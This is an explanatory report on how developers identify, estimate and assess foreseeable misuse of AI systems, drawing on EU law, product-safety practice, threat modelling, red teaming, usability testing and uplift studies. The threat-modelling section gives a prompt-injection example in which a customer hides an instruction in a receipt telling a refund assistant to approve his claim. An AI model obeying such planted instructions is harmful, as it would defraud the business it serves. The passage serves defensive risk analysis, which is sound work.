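# Assessing the misuse of AI systems and deciding when a formal risk assessment is required

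## What counts as misuse of an AI system, and when is it accidental?

Misuse assessment is the part of AI safety work in which a developer asks how people might use a system in harmful ways the developer did not intend. The developer then changes the system where that would reduce the danger, and decides how much formal scrutiny the remaining danger deserves. Most of the ideas come from older fields, chiefly the safety engineering of machinery and medical devices. Misuse can be deliberate or accidental. A fraudster who clones a stranger's voice misuses a system, and so does a driver who trusts a steering aid to do all the driving.

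In this report, a provider is an organisation that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. For example, a company that sells software for sorting job applications is a provider, and an employer that uses the software to sort applications is a deployer.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Defining misuse requires some account of proper use, which the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, provides. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the Act's definitions, defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". Under the Act, this purpose is the one stated in the instructions for use, the sales and promotional material and the technical documentation, so a private intention does not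 count.

The Act next defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use of an AI system "in a way that is not in accordance with ..." that a provider could foresee from how people behave or how other systems, including other AI systems, interact with the product. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but left both definitions unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows.

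A system's intended purpose includes its conditions of use, so a person can misuse the system while pursuing the goal the provider sold it for. For example, if a triage tool's instructions require a doctor to check every suggestion, a clinic that uses it for faster triage but skips the check is using the tool outside its intended purpose.

Neither definition mentions motive. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard (prEN 18228) that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released for comment in May 2026, repeats the Act's definition and adds two notes. The first is that foreseeable behaviour includes the behaviour of all types of relevant users, and the second is that reasonably foreseeable misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". The draft may change, but the second note will probably stay because it is long established. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the international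 standard on risk management for medical devices, has the same one.

In this report, misuse means using an AI system outside its intended purpose in a way that can cause harm. The Act's definition has no harm condition, but harmless uses outside the intended purpose, such as writing birthday poems with a coding assistant, are not a safety problem. Misuse is intentional when the person means to cause harm or knows that the provider forbids the use. It is accidental when the person misunderstands what the system is for or how far to rely on it.

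### Misuse, failure and harm from a system that works

AI can cause harm without being misused, and the injured person may be unable to tell whether misuse was involved.

Intentional misuse is the most familiar kind. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives the example of a malicious actor who develops a weapon using a model's biological capabilities, which also serve medical research well. The attacker depends on the model performing well.

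*The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) describes accidental misuse by drivers who treat a semi-autonomous car as fully autonomous, taking their hands off the wheel or even leaving the driver's seat while the car is moving. The paper defines this kind of risk for an "ideal" system, one with no defects, so the misuse arises because drivers expect more than the car's maker promised.

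An AI system can fail without being misused. For example, a court might transcribe testimony with speech-recognition software sold for that purpose and get a badly wrong transcript because the witness speaks African American Vernacular English. Tan and colleagues trace such failures to training data with too few speakers of minority dialects.

Finally, a system can cause harm even when it works and is used as intended. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that must move into the right lane for an approaching turn. The car could meet that requirement and still force the driver behind to brake hard. Khlaaf therefore adds a separate safety rule that the car may not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2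 metres per second squared. Khlaaf argues that AI developers too often assume a system is safe because it does what they intended.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Identity checks on customers may stop a weapon-maker but do nothing for the witness in the courtroom. Better training data would help the witness and might help the weapon-maker too. A developer who looks only for misuse will miss the lane change, so misuse assessment can be only part of a safety programme.

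A single incident can involve both a system failure and accidental misuse. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Correcting either the malfunction or the crew's failure to intervene might have prevented the grounding.

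Whether misuse is accidental or intentional also depends on what the person knew, which an outside observer often cannot see. A driver who lets go of the wheel may believe the car can cope. If the car slows to a stop whenever it senses no hands, and the driver finds a way to fool the sensor, that belief is no longer a plausible excuse. Intentional misuse need not be malicious. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical-device rules, mentions a hospital technician who disables the safety alarms on a respirator so that nobody sets them off through distraction. The technician means well and knows what an alarm is for. The consultancy classifies this as "abnormal use", along with sabotage and gross negligence, rather than as foreseeable misuse. That seems too generous to manufacturers, because staff who silence a nuisance alarm are behaving quite predictably, and under the medical-device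 standard foreseeable misuse can be intentional.

### The provider's own words draw the line

The same act can be misuse of one product and proper use of another. For example, an examination board that marks national exams with software for scoring written English is misusing it if the provider sells it for feedback on ungraded homework. If the provider advertises it for marking exams, the board is using it as intended, and an unfair mark is a failure of the product.

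Providers have an incentive to describe a system's purpose narrowly and call everything else misuse. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) try to remove that incentive. "High-risk" is the EU AI Act's label for uses that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it brings heavier duties. Under the draft, a provider that presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses has in effect intended those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the examples or product positioning promote it.

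If a general-purpose assistant's terms rule out hiring decisions but its website shows a recruiter ranking applicants with it, an employer who uses it the same way is probably not misusing it under the draft's reasoning. The draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means, but the reasoning follows closely from a definition that counts sales material as evidence of purpose.

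CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* raises a harder case. Suppose Microsoft's acceptable-use policy forbids customers to filter job applications with its assistant Copilot, but an employee of a customer screens CVs with it anyway. For Microsoft this is misuse, provided its marketing is consistent with its policy. The misuse is accidental if the employee didn't know of the ban, and many people never read such policies. The employer is in a worse position than Microsoft, because an organisation that changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one can take on a provider's legal duties. A lawyer quoted in the article calls these provisions a "massive time bomb". It is unclear whether one employee acting without the employer's knowledge changes the system's purpose for the whole company. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines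 on how such responsibilities pass along the supply chain.

### Where the idea comes from

A provider's documents determine whether a use is misuse, but not whether the provider should have foreseen it. For the second question, AI law draws on product-safety law, where courts and legislators have debated foreseeable behaviour for decades.

An American case shows how far the duty can reach. In June 1969, two girls in Maryland, aged 15 and 17, decided that a lit candle had no scent, and the younger one poured Faberge cologne onto it to make it scented. The cologne was about 82 per cent alcohol, its vapour could ignite at roughly room temperature, and the bottle had no warning. The flames burned the older girl, Nancy Moran. A jury awarded her $27,000, but the trial judge threw out the verdict and a first appeal court agreed with him, on the ground that Faberge could not have foreseen such a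 use.

In *Moran v. Faberge* (1975), the Court of Appeals of Maryland, the state's highest court, restored the award and held that a maker's duty to warn of hidden dangers extends beyond the intended use to every reasonably foreseeable one. It was enough that a jury could find it foreseeable that cologne would come near a flame in an ordinary home, and Faberge did not need to predict that a girl would use it to scent a candle. The court also quoted a standard legal commentary on the limits of this duty, which says that a chair-maker should expect someone to stand on the chair, but a shoemaker is not liable to a customer who insists on wearing a size too small. The court saw a "vast middle ground" between such extremes, where American courts had disagreed about whether a carmaker should foresee collisions.

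The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), on machinery, puts the principle into a definition that covers uses the instructions do not intend but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The AI Act's wording closely follows this definition, but adds sales material to the instructions as evidence of a system's purpose. It also adds interaction with other systems as a source of misuse, which was less of a concern for designers of machines such as lathes.

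Liability law is moving the same way. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use when they judge whether a product is defective, and a contract cannot exclude the maker's liability to an injured person. Under the directive's recitals, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children, and warnings alone do not make a defective product safe. But the recitals also tie foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A criminal's misuse may therefore belong in a provider's risk assessment without counting as foreseeable use in a compensation claim, though no court has yet tested that reading.

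Research on pilots, plant operators and other people who work with automatic machinery is a second source for the study of accidental misuse. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads people to monitor poorly or make bad decisions. Disuse is neglecting it, and false alarms are a common cause; the respirator technician is an example. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a task without regard for how this affects the people who remain responsible for it. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an operator's carelessness may have begun with the design.

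In that tradition, misuse is inadvertent. Much of the writing on AI risk has come to use the word in almost the opposite sense. Chin notes that authors often divide AI risks by intent into accidents and misuse, so "misuse" covers only malicious use. The product-safety definition is wider than either of these. It is also safer to work from, because a team that thinks of misuse only as malicious will not look for the driver who trusts the system too much.

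### The vocabulary of risk and the order of work

A hazard is a potential source of harm. The medical-device standard defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment; AI rules add damage to fundamental rights, such as discrimination. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. In Khlaaf's example, the hazard is a language model's biased output, which harms some groups of people. To state the risk, an assessor has to add how severe the harm could be (here "critical", with possible injuries to several people) and how likely it is (between one in a thousand and one in ten).

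A safeguard is any measure in the model, the product or its terms of access that makes misuse rarer or less harmful. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Screening is a short first check to decide whether a system needs a formal risk assessment. A formal risk assessment is a documented analysis of the risks and safeguards, and named people review and approve it.

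A developer usually starts by listing the misuses it can foresee and estimating how likely and how harmful each one is. It then changes the system's objectives or design to remove or reduce the worst of them, and screens the remaining risk to decide whether it calls for a formal assessment. After release, it monitors the system and revisits the list when something new turns up. The machinery directive sets out a similar cycle, but requires every manufacturer of machinery to carry out a risk assessment. AI systems range from spelling correctors to models that could help build a weapon, so their developers have to decide whether a formal assessment is needed.

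An invented service illustrates these steps. A small company wants to help people who are losing their speech to illnesses such as motor neurone disease. The patient or a relative uploads old recordings, the service builds a synthetic copy of the patient's voice, and a tablet uses it to speak the sentences the patient types. The company's website, instructions and technical documents describe only this purpose. As first planned, however, the service clones the voice in any recording a customer uploads, without checking whose voice it is or whether that person agreed.

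## How do developers find the ways a system could be misused?

People who commission a system describe what they want it to do, but seldom what it must not do, because that seems too obvious to mention. In *Building in security instead of testing it in*, an article for the engineers who work out what software has to do, van Deursen and Cannegieter point out that someone needs to ask outright whether the client wants a user to change a price by accident, or an administrator to hide mistakes by editing the log files. The client will say "Of course not!", but if nobody asks, the programmers have to decide for themselves what to prevent.

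Developers use several methods to find ways a system could be misused. Most come from computer security, and they reveal deliberate attacks more readily than misuse by well-meaning people who misunderstand the system.

### Misuse cases

A use case is a step-by-step description of someone using a system to do something useful, such as a customer ordering goods from an online shop. Around 2000, Sindre and Opdahl, two researchers in Norway, proposed describing unwanted uses with the same care. In *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, they define a misuse case as a function that the system should not allow, meaning a completed sequence of actions that ends in loss for the organisation or another stakeholder. They call the person who starts it a "mis-actor".

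The analyst writes the ordinary use cases first, because "If there is nothing to use, there is nothing to misuse". The analyst then lists the likely mis-actors and names them as precisely as possible, since "competitor" is more informative about motive than "crook". Finally, the analyst checks which ordinary features each misuse depends on, because many attacks consist largely of normal use. In Sindre and Opdahl's example of an online shop, an attacker can flood the system through its everyday functions, and one defence is to block repeated registrations.

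Each misuse case then gets a written description. In one of their examples, a thief obtains the shop operator's password. The description lists the conditions the theft depends on: the shop has an operator account with special powers, and the operator can log on to it over the network. It gives the worst outcome, in which the thief keeps those powers indefinitely and nobody catches her. It also records that the shop could lose sales and its customers' confidence, and that the customers could lose their privacy or, if the thief finds their card numbers, their money. The list of conditions is probably the most useful part, because removing any one of them prevents that version of the misuse.

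Sindre and Opdahl advise against choosing defences at this stage. The requirement is that the theft should not happen, and how to prevent it is a design decision for later. But a misuse case can already show that a feature isn't worth building. A feature may be cheap to build and useful but unnecessary, yet allow a dangerous misuse that would be expensive to prevent. The cost of prevention is part of the feature's cost, so the team may do better to drop the feature.

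The written record is also useful after release. A team may have chosen a cheap, weak defence because an attack seemed unlikely, and then someone publishes instructions for it. With the misuse case on file, the team can raise its estimate of the risk and trace which parts of the design to review. The analysis is also worth repeating once the team has chosen its defences, because attackers will look for other openings. Scenario Plus' *Misuse Cases* compares this to chess. If a driver locks the car to prevent theft, the analyst has to consider how a thief would respond to the lock.

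All of this suits intentional misuse better than accidental misuse. Sindre and Opdahl's template has a field for the misuser's profile, where an analyst can note that a misuse is likely to happen by accident, but their worked example profiles a highly skilled person with criminal intent. Van Deursen and Cannegieter describe accidents separately as "confuse cases", in which a legitimate user does damage without understanding the consequences. In their example, a salesperson opens one customer's order and chooses "delete all orders", meaning all of that customer's orders, but the system deletes every customer's orders. Van Deursen and Cannegieter add that a confirmation request would not have helped, because the salesperson had misunderstood what the function did. Many warnings on AI products have the same weakness because they ask people to confirm something they have already misunderstood.

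A lighter version of the method is to fill in sentence templates. Microsoft's *harms modeling* guidance offers four, for intended use, unintended use, system error and misuse. The template for unintended use is roughly "If [user] tried to use [feature] for [purpose], then [person] could suffer [harm]." A completed version might read, "If a landlord tried to use the meeting summariser to summarise a lease, then a tenant could lose a right that the summary left out." The template for misuse begins with a malicious actor, so a team that filled in only that one would miss the landlord's mistake.

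### Threat modelling, checklists and expert testing

Threat modelling starts from the assets worth protecting, rather than from the system's features as misuse cases do. Developers ask who might want to harm those assets and how an attacker could reach them. Suppose a shop plans an AI assistant that reads customers' complaints and can issue refunds. The assets are the shop's money and its customers' records, and one possible attacker is a customer who wants a refund he isn't owed. The developers trace his message through the system and ask what he could do at each point. They find that the assistant reads attached receipts, so he could hide an instruction in a receipt telling the assistant to approve his claim, an attack known as prompt injection.

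Teams check each part of the system against a fixed list of threats so that they don't have to rely on inspiration. The best-known list for ordinary software is Microsoft's STRIDE, whose initials stand for six kinds of attack, beginning with spoofing (pretending to be someone else) and tampering. Microsoft's *RAI Planning* describes seven threats specific to AI. Three are attacks on a model: corrupting the material it learns from, crafting inputs that it misjudges, and prompt injection. The others are tampering with outputs, making bias worse, leaking private information and "misuse escalation". None of the seven labels specifically refers to honest users who misunderstand the system, although "misuse escalation" may be broad enough to include them.

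Risk taxonomies are lists of risks that researchers compile from earlier studies and past incidents. Used as checklists, they can alert a team to harms that none of its members has encountered, but choosing the relevant risks is difficult. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) note in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* that some taxonomies are "top ten" lists while others contain thousands of risks, and that they offer little or no guidance on which risks apply to a given use. For example, a foundation model (a general model that can serve many purposes) may occasionally produce a false summary, which matters little in a summary of a film review but a great deal in a summary of a legal contract.

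One proposed approach is to base the assessment on how the system will be used. An employer that plans to analyse videos of job interviews would look separately at the general field (hiring), the specific task, the context, the data, the model and the prompts. The context includes who will see the results, because sending the analysis outside the company creates new risks. If the employer later uses the same model for another task, it can reuse its findings about the model but has to examine the new task and context.

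Piorkowski and colleagues suggest that attacks through prompts matter less when a model stays inside an organisation that controls its use. That is true only if the controls work on employees. Van Deursen and Cannegieter warn that insiders can be especially hard to catch, because they know how the system works and can cover their tracks.

Another difficulty is that no single person knows the whole system. One person chose the data, another wrote the prompts, and the company may have bought the model from a supplier that discloses little about it. The *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance* (2025), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, addresses this through interviews. Assessors send questions and collect documents beforehand, then begin the interviews by establishing how the system works.

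Desk analysis will still miss things, so developers also have experts attack the system before its release, which is called red teaming. The developer and the testers first agree which harms to look for. The testers then try to produce those harms with a version as close as possible to the one that will be released, and record what worked. After the developer makes changes, the testers repeat the successful attacks and try variations. Some testers need skill in attacking software, and others need to know the subject, since it takes a chemist to tell whether a dangerous-looking recipe would work. Even if every attack fails, the system could still be misused in ways these testers did not find in the time they had.

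### Watching people who mean no harm

Experts are poor stand-ins for honest users because they already know what the system is and where it tends to fail. Medical device makers have a more suitable method, use-error analysis, which safety rules require. A use error is something a user does, or fails to do, that produces a result the maker did not intend or the user did not expect. The term does not imply that anyone is to blame, and the cause is often the design.

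The maker starts on paper, breaking the use of the device into small steps and asking what the user must notice, understand and do at each one. For example, a nurse setting the dose on an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, has to see the decimal point on the display, know which unit the pump uses and press the right keys. She could get any of these wrong, so the maker works out what would happen to the patient in each case.

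Next, the maker watches people like the intended users do the riskiest steps in a realistic setting. The observers don't help the users, since no one from the company will be there on a night shift. They record near misses as well as errors, and afterwards ask the users what they thought was happening. The answers matter as much as the errors, because two nurses can press the same wrong key for different reasons. One nurse's finger may have slipped, while the other may have misunderstood the units. The maker then changes the design and tests it again.

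Not every use error is misuse in this report's sense, since the nurse whose finger slips is using the pump for its intended purpose. But the same observations can also reveal accidental misuse, because they show what people believe a product is for. For software, Van Deursen and Cannegieter make the related suggestion of inviting people who know nothing about the system to the sessions where the team looks for problems.

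With AI systems, developers often most need to check users' beliefs about how far to trust the output. The US standards agency NIST advises developers to study the intended setting, or conditions close to it, and to establish whether a system will support human decisions or replace them. Busy users can end up letting a system sold as support make decisions for them. A short laboratory test may not reveal this, because participants know they are being watched and have not yet had months of good results to make them careless. The crew of the *Royal Majesty*, a cruise ship that ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned, might well have checked their position diligently if someone had observed them on their first day. Finding this kind of misuse takes a longer trial with people doing their real work.

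### The voice service's first list

The company that plans to rebuild patients' voices can now record what it has found. The table shows four of its entries, all invented for this example.

| Actor | Route | Harm | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster | Uploads a clip of a young man from social media, then phones his grandmother in his voice to ask for money | The grandmother loses her savings | The grandmother, once she speaks to her real grandson; the company sees only an ordinary upload |
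| A former partner | Uploads old voice messages and leaves abusive recordings for the victim's friends and employer in the victim's own voice | Distress, broken friendships and perhaps a lost job | The victim, when people react; she may never learn which service made the voice |
| A carer | Types a patient's consent to a procedure and plays it to the clinic by telephone, believing this is allowed | The patient has a procedure she did not agree to | Perhaps nobody until the patient objects; the clinic hears her voice and the carer sees nothing wrong |
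| A patient living alone | Relies on the voice in an emergency call, and it misreads the house number | The ambulance arrives late | The ambulance crew, at the wrong door |

With a threat model, developers would quickly identify the fraudster and the former partner. The carer's case is much harder to find because there is no attacker and nothing malfunctions. Somebody would have to spend time with carers to learn that they already make calls on patients' behalf and see the new voice as a more convenient way to do it.

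The emergency call counts as accidental misuse only if the company has said that the voice is unsuitable for such calls. Otherwise the wrong address is a product failure. The company would not be the first to notice any of the four cases, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that the voice is not being misused.

### What the US Defense Department asks its teams

The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) turned many of these methods into questions in its *Responsible AI Toolkit*, for the teams that build or buy the department's AI systems. Early in a project, the team considers what could go wrong if people used the system for a purpose nobody had in mind when the department built or bought it. The team also considers what could happen if someone combined the system with other components, including technology that does not exist yet, or trained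 it on new kinds of data. It records its response to each risk and the residual risk. It also writes short "statements of concern", each with an estimate of impact and likelihood, and tracks them through the project.

In a companion questionnaire, CDAO asks the team who is testing for intentional or unintentional misuse that could cause harm or hinder the mission. It also asks who is monitoring for misuse, who is testing for attacks and who is watching for a decline in the users' own abilities. The wording is better than most because a team has to name someone to test for accidental misuse and cannot just point to a test against hackers. But the team only has to give a name, and the questionnaire does not cover how to run the test or when to stop.

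Two versions of the early-stage questions were online in September 2025. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* tells teams to look well beyond the operation itself, to effects on society, the environment and political and economic structures. The other version doesn't have this list, but both contain the same question about using a system for other purposes.

The Defense Innovation Unit, the part of the department that brings in commercial technology, has its own worksheets, first published in November 2021. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *DIU Issues Step-by-Step Guidelines for Defense Stakeholders to Responsibly Use AI* that suppliers and officials use them to work through who might use a technology, whom it might harm, what the harms might be and how to avoid them. The unit wrote them specifically for its own programmes, according to the Air Force's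 960th Cyberspace Wing.

It is uncertain whether teams still answer these questions in late 2026. CDAO added a toolkit for generative AI in December 2024, and its *Responsible AI* page still presented both toolkits as essential resources in September 2025. In January 2026, the department issued a strategy that put speed first. According to the passage quoted in R Street's *Tech leader*, the strategy required CDAO to align all existing AI policy guidance with it.

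The strategy also changed what "Responsible AI" means. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, the term now involves using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Suppliers state in these policies, among other places, what their systems should not be used for, so the department may now consider a use responsible even if the supplier forbids it.

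The office behind the toolkit is also short of staff. It had filled three of its 10 authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The department's coordinating council for this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to a summary of the GAO report in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials blamed other priorities, including work on the generative AI toolkit. According to the same summary, the Marine Corps responded that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where some of the most dangerous systems presumably are.

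In November 2026 the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across the government. The office has removed details of its staff and structure from its website, as Vincent reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026), though its head announced that existing programmes would continue "uninterrupted". GAO found that the department's guidance still put CDAO in charge of Responsible AI in January 2026, and that one of its branches planned to collect lessons from the use of Responsible AI tools. So the department has probably not abandoned the toolkit outright, but much of the institution that would check the answers to its questions is gone.

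### How good are people at foreseeing misuse?

The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* covers a pilot in which 11 technology companies used the worksheets on live prototypes that year. Some of the first answers were so short that officials could not tell whether the project met the guidelines. The unit roughly estimated that each worksheet took two to six hours of work at each stage, varying considerably with the project's risk. Questions about possible harms were among those that could need the longest answers.

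On each project, those companies also had help from a programme manager, a technical expert and a dedicated team that included ethics specialists. Even so, one supplier hesitated to explain how it checked for unintended bias because it feared revealing commercial secrets. The unit had to promise confidentiality and make clear that it was not asking for source code. Without such reassurance, a supplier might well leave out the most worrying ways its system could be misused.

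The pilot had no comparison group. The unit noticed that companies with a solid grasp of responsible AI also tended to perform better overall, but competent companies may simply be good at both. The pilot also did not test whether the answers were complete. The unit considers the process successful when issues have surfaced and someone has documented them, which does not account for misuse that nobody thought of.

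The older methods began with even less evidence. When Sindre and Opdahl proposed their template, they had tried it only on several small examples, and they called for trials in industry. By 2008 they could review follow-up work, including empirical evaluations, in *Misuse Cases for Identifying System Dependability Threats*. That research predates general-purpose AI models. An analyst can work through an online shop's fixed set of functions one by one, whereas a chatbot will attempt almost any task a user types.

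Language models can now help developers look for possible misuses. Piorkowski and colleagues describe work by Herdel and colleagues on using these models to imagine a technology's uses and risks, and a system that Wang and colleagues built and tested to help people spot risks while writing prompts for a prototype. Piorkowski and colleagues conclude that none of the existing aids, which also include questionnaires for legislators and police forces, produces a set of risks fitted to the full context of a use. They were arguing for their own framework, so they had a reason to find fault with the others, but the criticism seems fair. A model can quickly suggest dozens of harms, but a team that receives them may be no better at recognising the few that matter.

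A proper test would give similar teams the same system, let only some of them use the tool, and score each team's list of harms against misuse the teams did not know about. Counting the harms is not enough, because a long list can still omit a case such as a carer giving consent in a patient's voice. Comparing forecasts with real incidents is an even harder test.

Without such scores, practitioners' experience gives some indication of where the gaps are. Van Deursen and Cannegieter believe that most functional security problems arise because nobody specified what should happen when a condition is not met. For instance, a designer writes down what the system does if the user is authorised, but leaves the programmer to guess what it should do otherwise. They also observe that people tend to imagine threats from outside the organisation and overlook those from within. Both gaps leave a system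 open to misuse by authorised users in situations slightly different from those the designer expected.

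## How do they estimate how likely and how harmful the misuse is?

A team that has listed the ways people could misuse its system can rarely deal with all of them at once, so it needs to know roughly how much harm each would do. The usual starting point is expected harm, meaning the harm that a misuse would cause in an average year:

expected harm added = (attempts × share that succeed × harm of each success) − harm that would have happened without the system

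For accidental misuse, an "attempt" is an occasion when someone misunderstands the system, and it "succeeds" if the misunderstanding does harm.

It is easy to forget to subtract the harm that people would have caused without the AI system. People wrote threatening letters before chatbots existed, so a chatbot that helps with a thousand of them has added only the letters that people would not otherwise have written, plus whatever it did to make the others more frightening. Researchers call how much more a person can achieve with a system than with other available means "uplift".

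Subtracting the harm that people could have caused with other tools makes sense when a team is deciding whether to release or change a system. It doesn't settle who is to blame, and someone who has lost money to a voice-cloning scam will not care that the fraudster could have cloned the voice elsewhere. A team can reasonably record both the total harm and the amount left after subtraction.

Expected harm also gives a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths the same weight as one certain death. Many people would work harder to prevent the possible catastrophe, so expected harm alone is a poor guide to the most severe misuses.

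### The voice service's first estimate

The company that plans to rebuild patients' voices can try the calculation on fraud and on honest mistakes, here with illustrative numbers. Suppose the service has 200,000 accounts and there is one attempted fraud a year for every 2,000 accounts, or 100 in total. If a fifth of them succeed and each costs the victim $9,000, victims lose $180,000 a year. If 60% of that fraud would have succeeded with other tools, the service adds the remaining 40%, or $72,000 a year.

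Suppose there is one accidental misuse a year for every 100 accounts, such as a carer making a call that the patient did not ask for. That makes 2,000 cases a year. If 5% of them do harm, at an average of $300 each, the total is $30,000. For simplicity, the company subtracts nothing, although some carers would have made the same mistake in their own voices.

Fraud looks like the bigger problem by more than two to one. But the company knows very little about how often people attempt fraud, because a fraudster's upload looks like any other. The table shows what happens if its estimate of that rate is ten times too high or too low.

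| True rate of attempts | Attempts a year | Successful frauds | Victims' losses | Losses the service adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per 20,000 accounts | 10 | 2 | $18,000 | $7,200 |
| One per 2,000 accounts (the estimate) | 100 | 20 | $180,000 | $72,000 |
| One per 200 accounts | 1,000 | 200 | $1,800,000 | $720,000 |

At the lowest rate, fraud adds about a quarter as much harm as honest mistakes do, and the company should probably start with the carers. At the highest rate, fraud adds 24 times as much. The two are equal at about one attempt per 4,800 accounts, so the company only needs to know whether its rate is above or below that figure, which is easier than finding the exact rate. The 60% doesn't need to be exact either, because honest mistakes would become the larger problem only if more than 83% of the fraud were possible with other tools.

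The $300 average may also be misleading. Most of the harmful calls may waste somebody's afternoon, while one leads to a medical procedure the patient did not want. The company would do better to take that case out of the average and consider it separately.

### Measuring accidental misuse

People who misunderstand a system usually have no reason to hide it, so a developer can observe a sample of users and count how many make the mistake. If 3 carers in 300 make an unrequested call this year, a similar share will probably do so next year, unless the product or its users change.

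Surveys are the cheapest way to start. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people online about where they looked for health information. Of the roughly 60 who had used chatbots, about 48% had followed the chatbot's advice and 19% had checked it against another source. People were less likely to follow or check advice from chatbots than information from search engines, health websites, forums or social media. The sample is small, and a survey like this can't show whether the advice was wrong or whether following it harmed anyone.

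An experiment can give more direct evidence of harm. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used chatbots, each running on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

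When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People without a chatbot did about as well as those using one at choosing an action, and significantly better at naming a condition.

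The transcripts partly explain this. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important symptoms, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. On average a model suggested 2.21 conditions, about a third of them right, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

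Such wrong decisions count as accidental misuse or as a product failure depending on how the provider describes the chatbot, but a developer needs to know how often they happen in either case.

The comparison group also changes the estimate of expected harm. More than half of the chatbot users chose the wrong course of action, but so did more than half of the people without a chatbot, so there is no sign in the study that the chatbots added harm through that decision. They do seem to have made people worse at recognising what might be wrong. A developer would have overestimated the harm from wrong decisions by testing only the chatbot users, and would have missed the problem by testing only the models.

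All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out symptoms that users leave out. Testing this would take another trial with real people. Bean and colleagues tried two substitutes for human participants, and neither worked. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a topic while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also had a language model play the patient, but the simulated patients did better than the human participants, and the two sets of results were only weakly related. The human participants were also imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might give a fuller account or panic.

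### Why past attacks are a weak guide

Counting past incidents works less well for intentional misuse. A fraudster whose uploads keep failing will look for a way round the check or move to a different service, and the company won't know which. A low rate of fraud last year could equally mean that the safeguards work, that criminals hadn't yet heard of the product, or that the company failed to notice the fraud. The rate can also jump within weeks if somebody publishes a method that works.

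Data from the wider world don't help much either. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), produced with guidance from over 30 countries and international organisations, concludes that AI-enabled scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity remain limited. Developers cannot wait for data on the worst misuses, such as biological attacks.

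They can, however, test in advance how much a system improves a person's chance of succeeding, which is one part of the calculation. In an uplift study, researchers give two groups the same task and let only one group use the model. The task is either a harmless substitute for the dangerous one or stops at a written plan. The study doesn't measure how many people would try.

### What uplift studies have found

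Most of the published uplift studies concern biology, and the early ones were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the studies since 2023 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Neither a 2024 randomised exercise with 15 teams nor a trial that Anthropic ran with 30 experts showed significant uplift. In a later trial, scores were 2.53 times as high with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as high with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, but the comparison lists no statistical test for those ratios.

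By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether a beginner could use those answers to carry out laboratory work.

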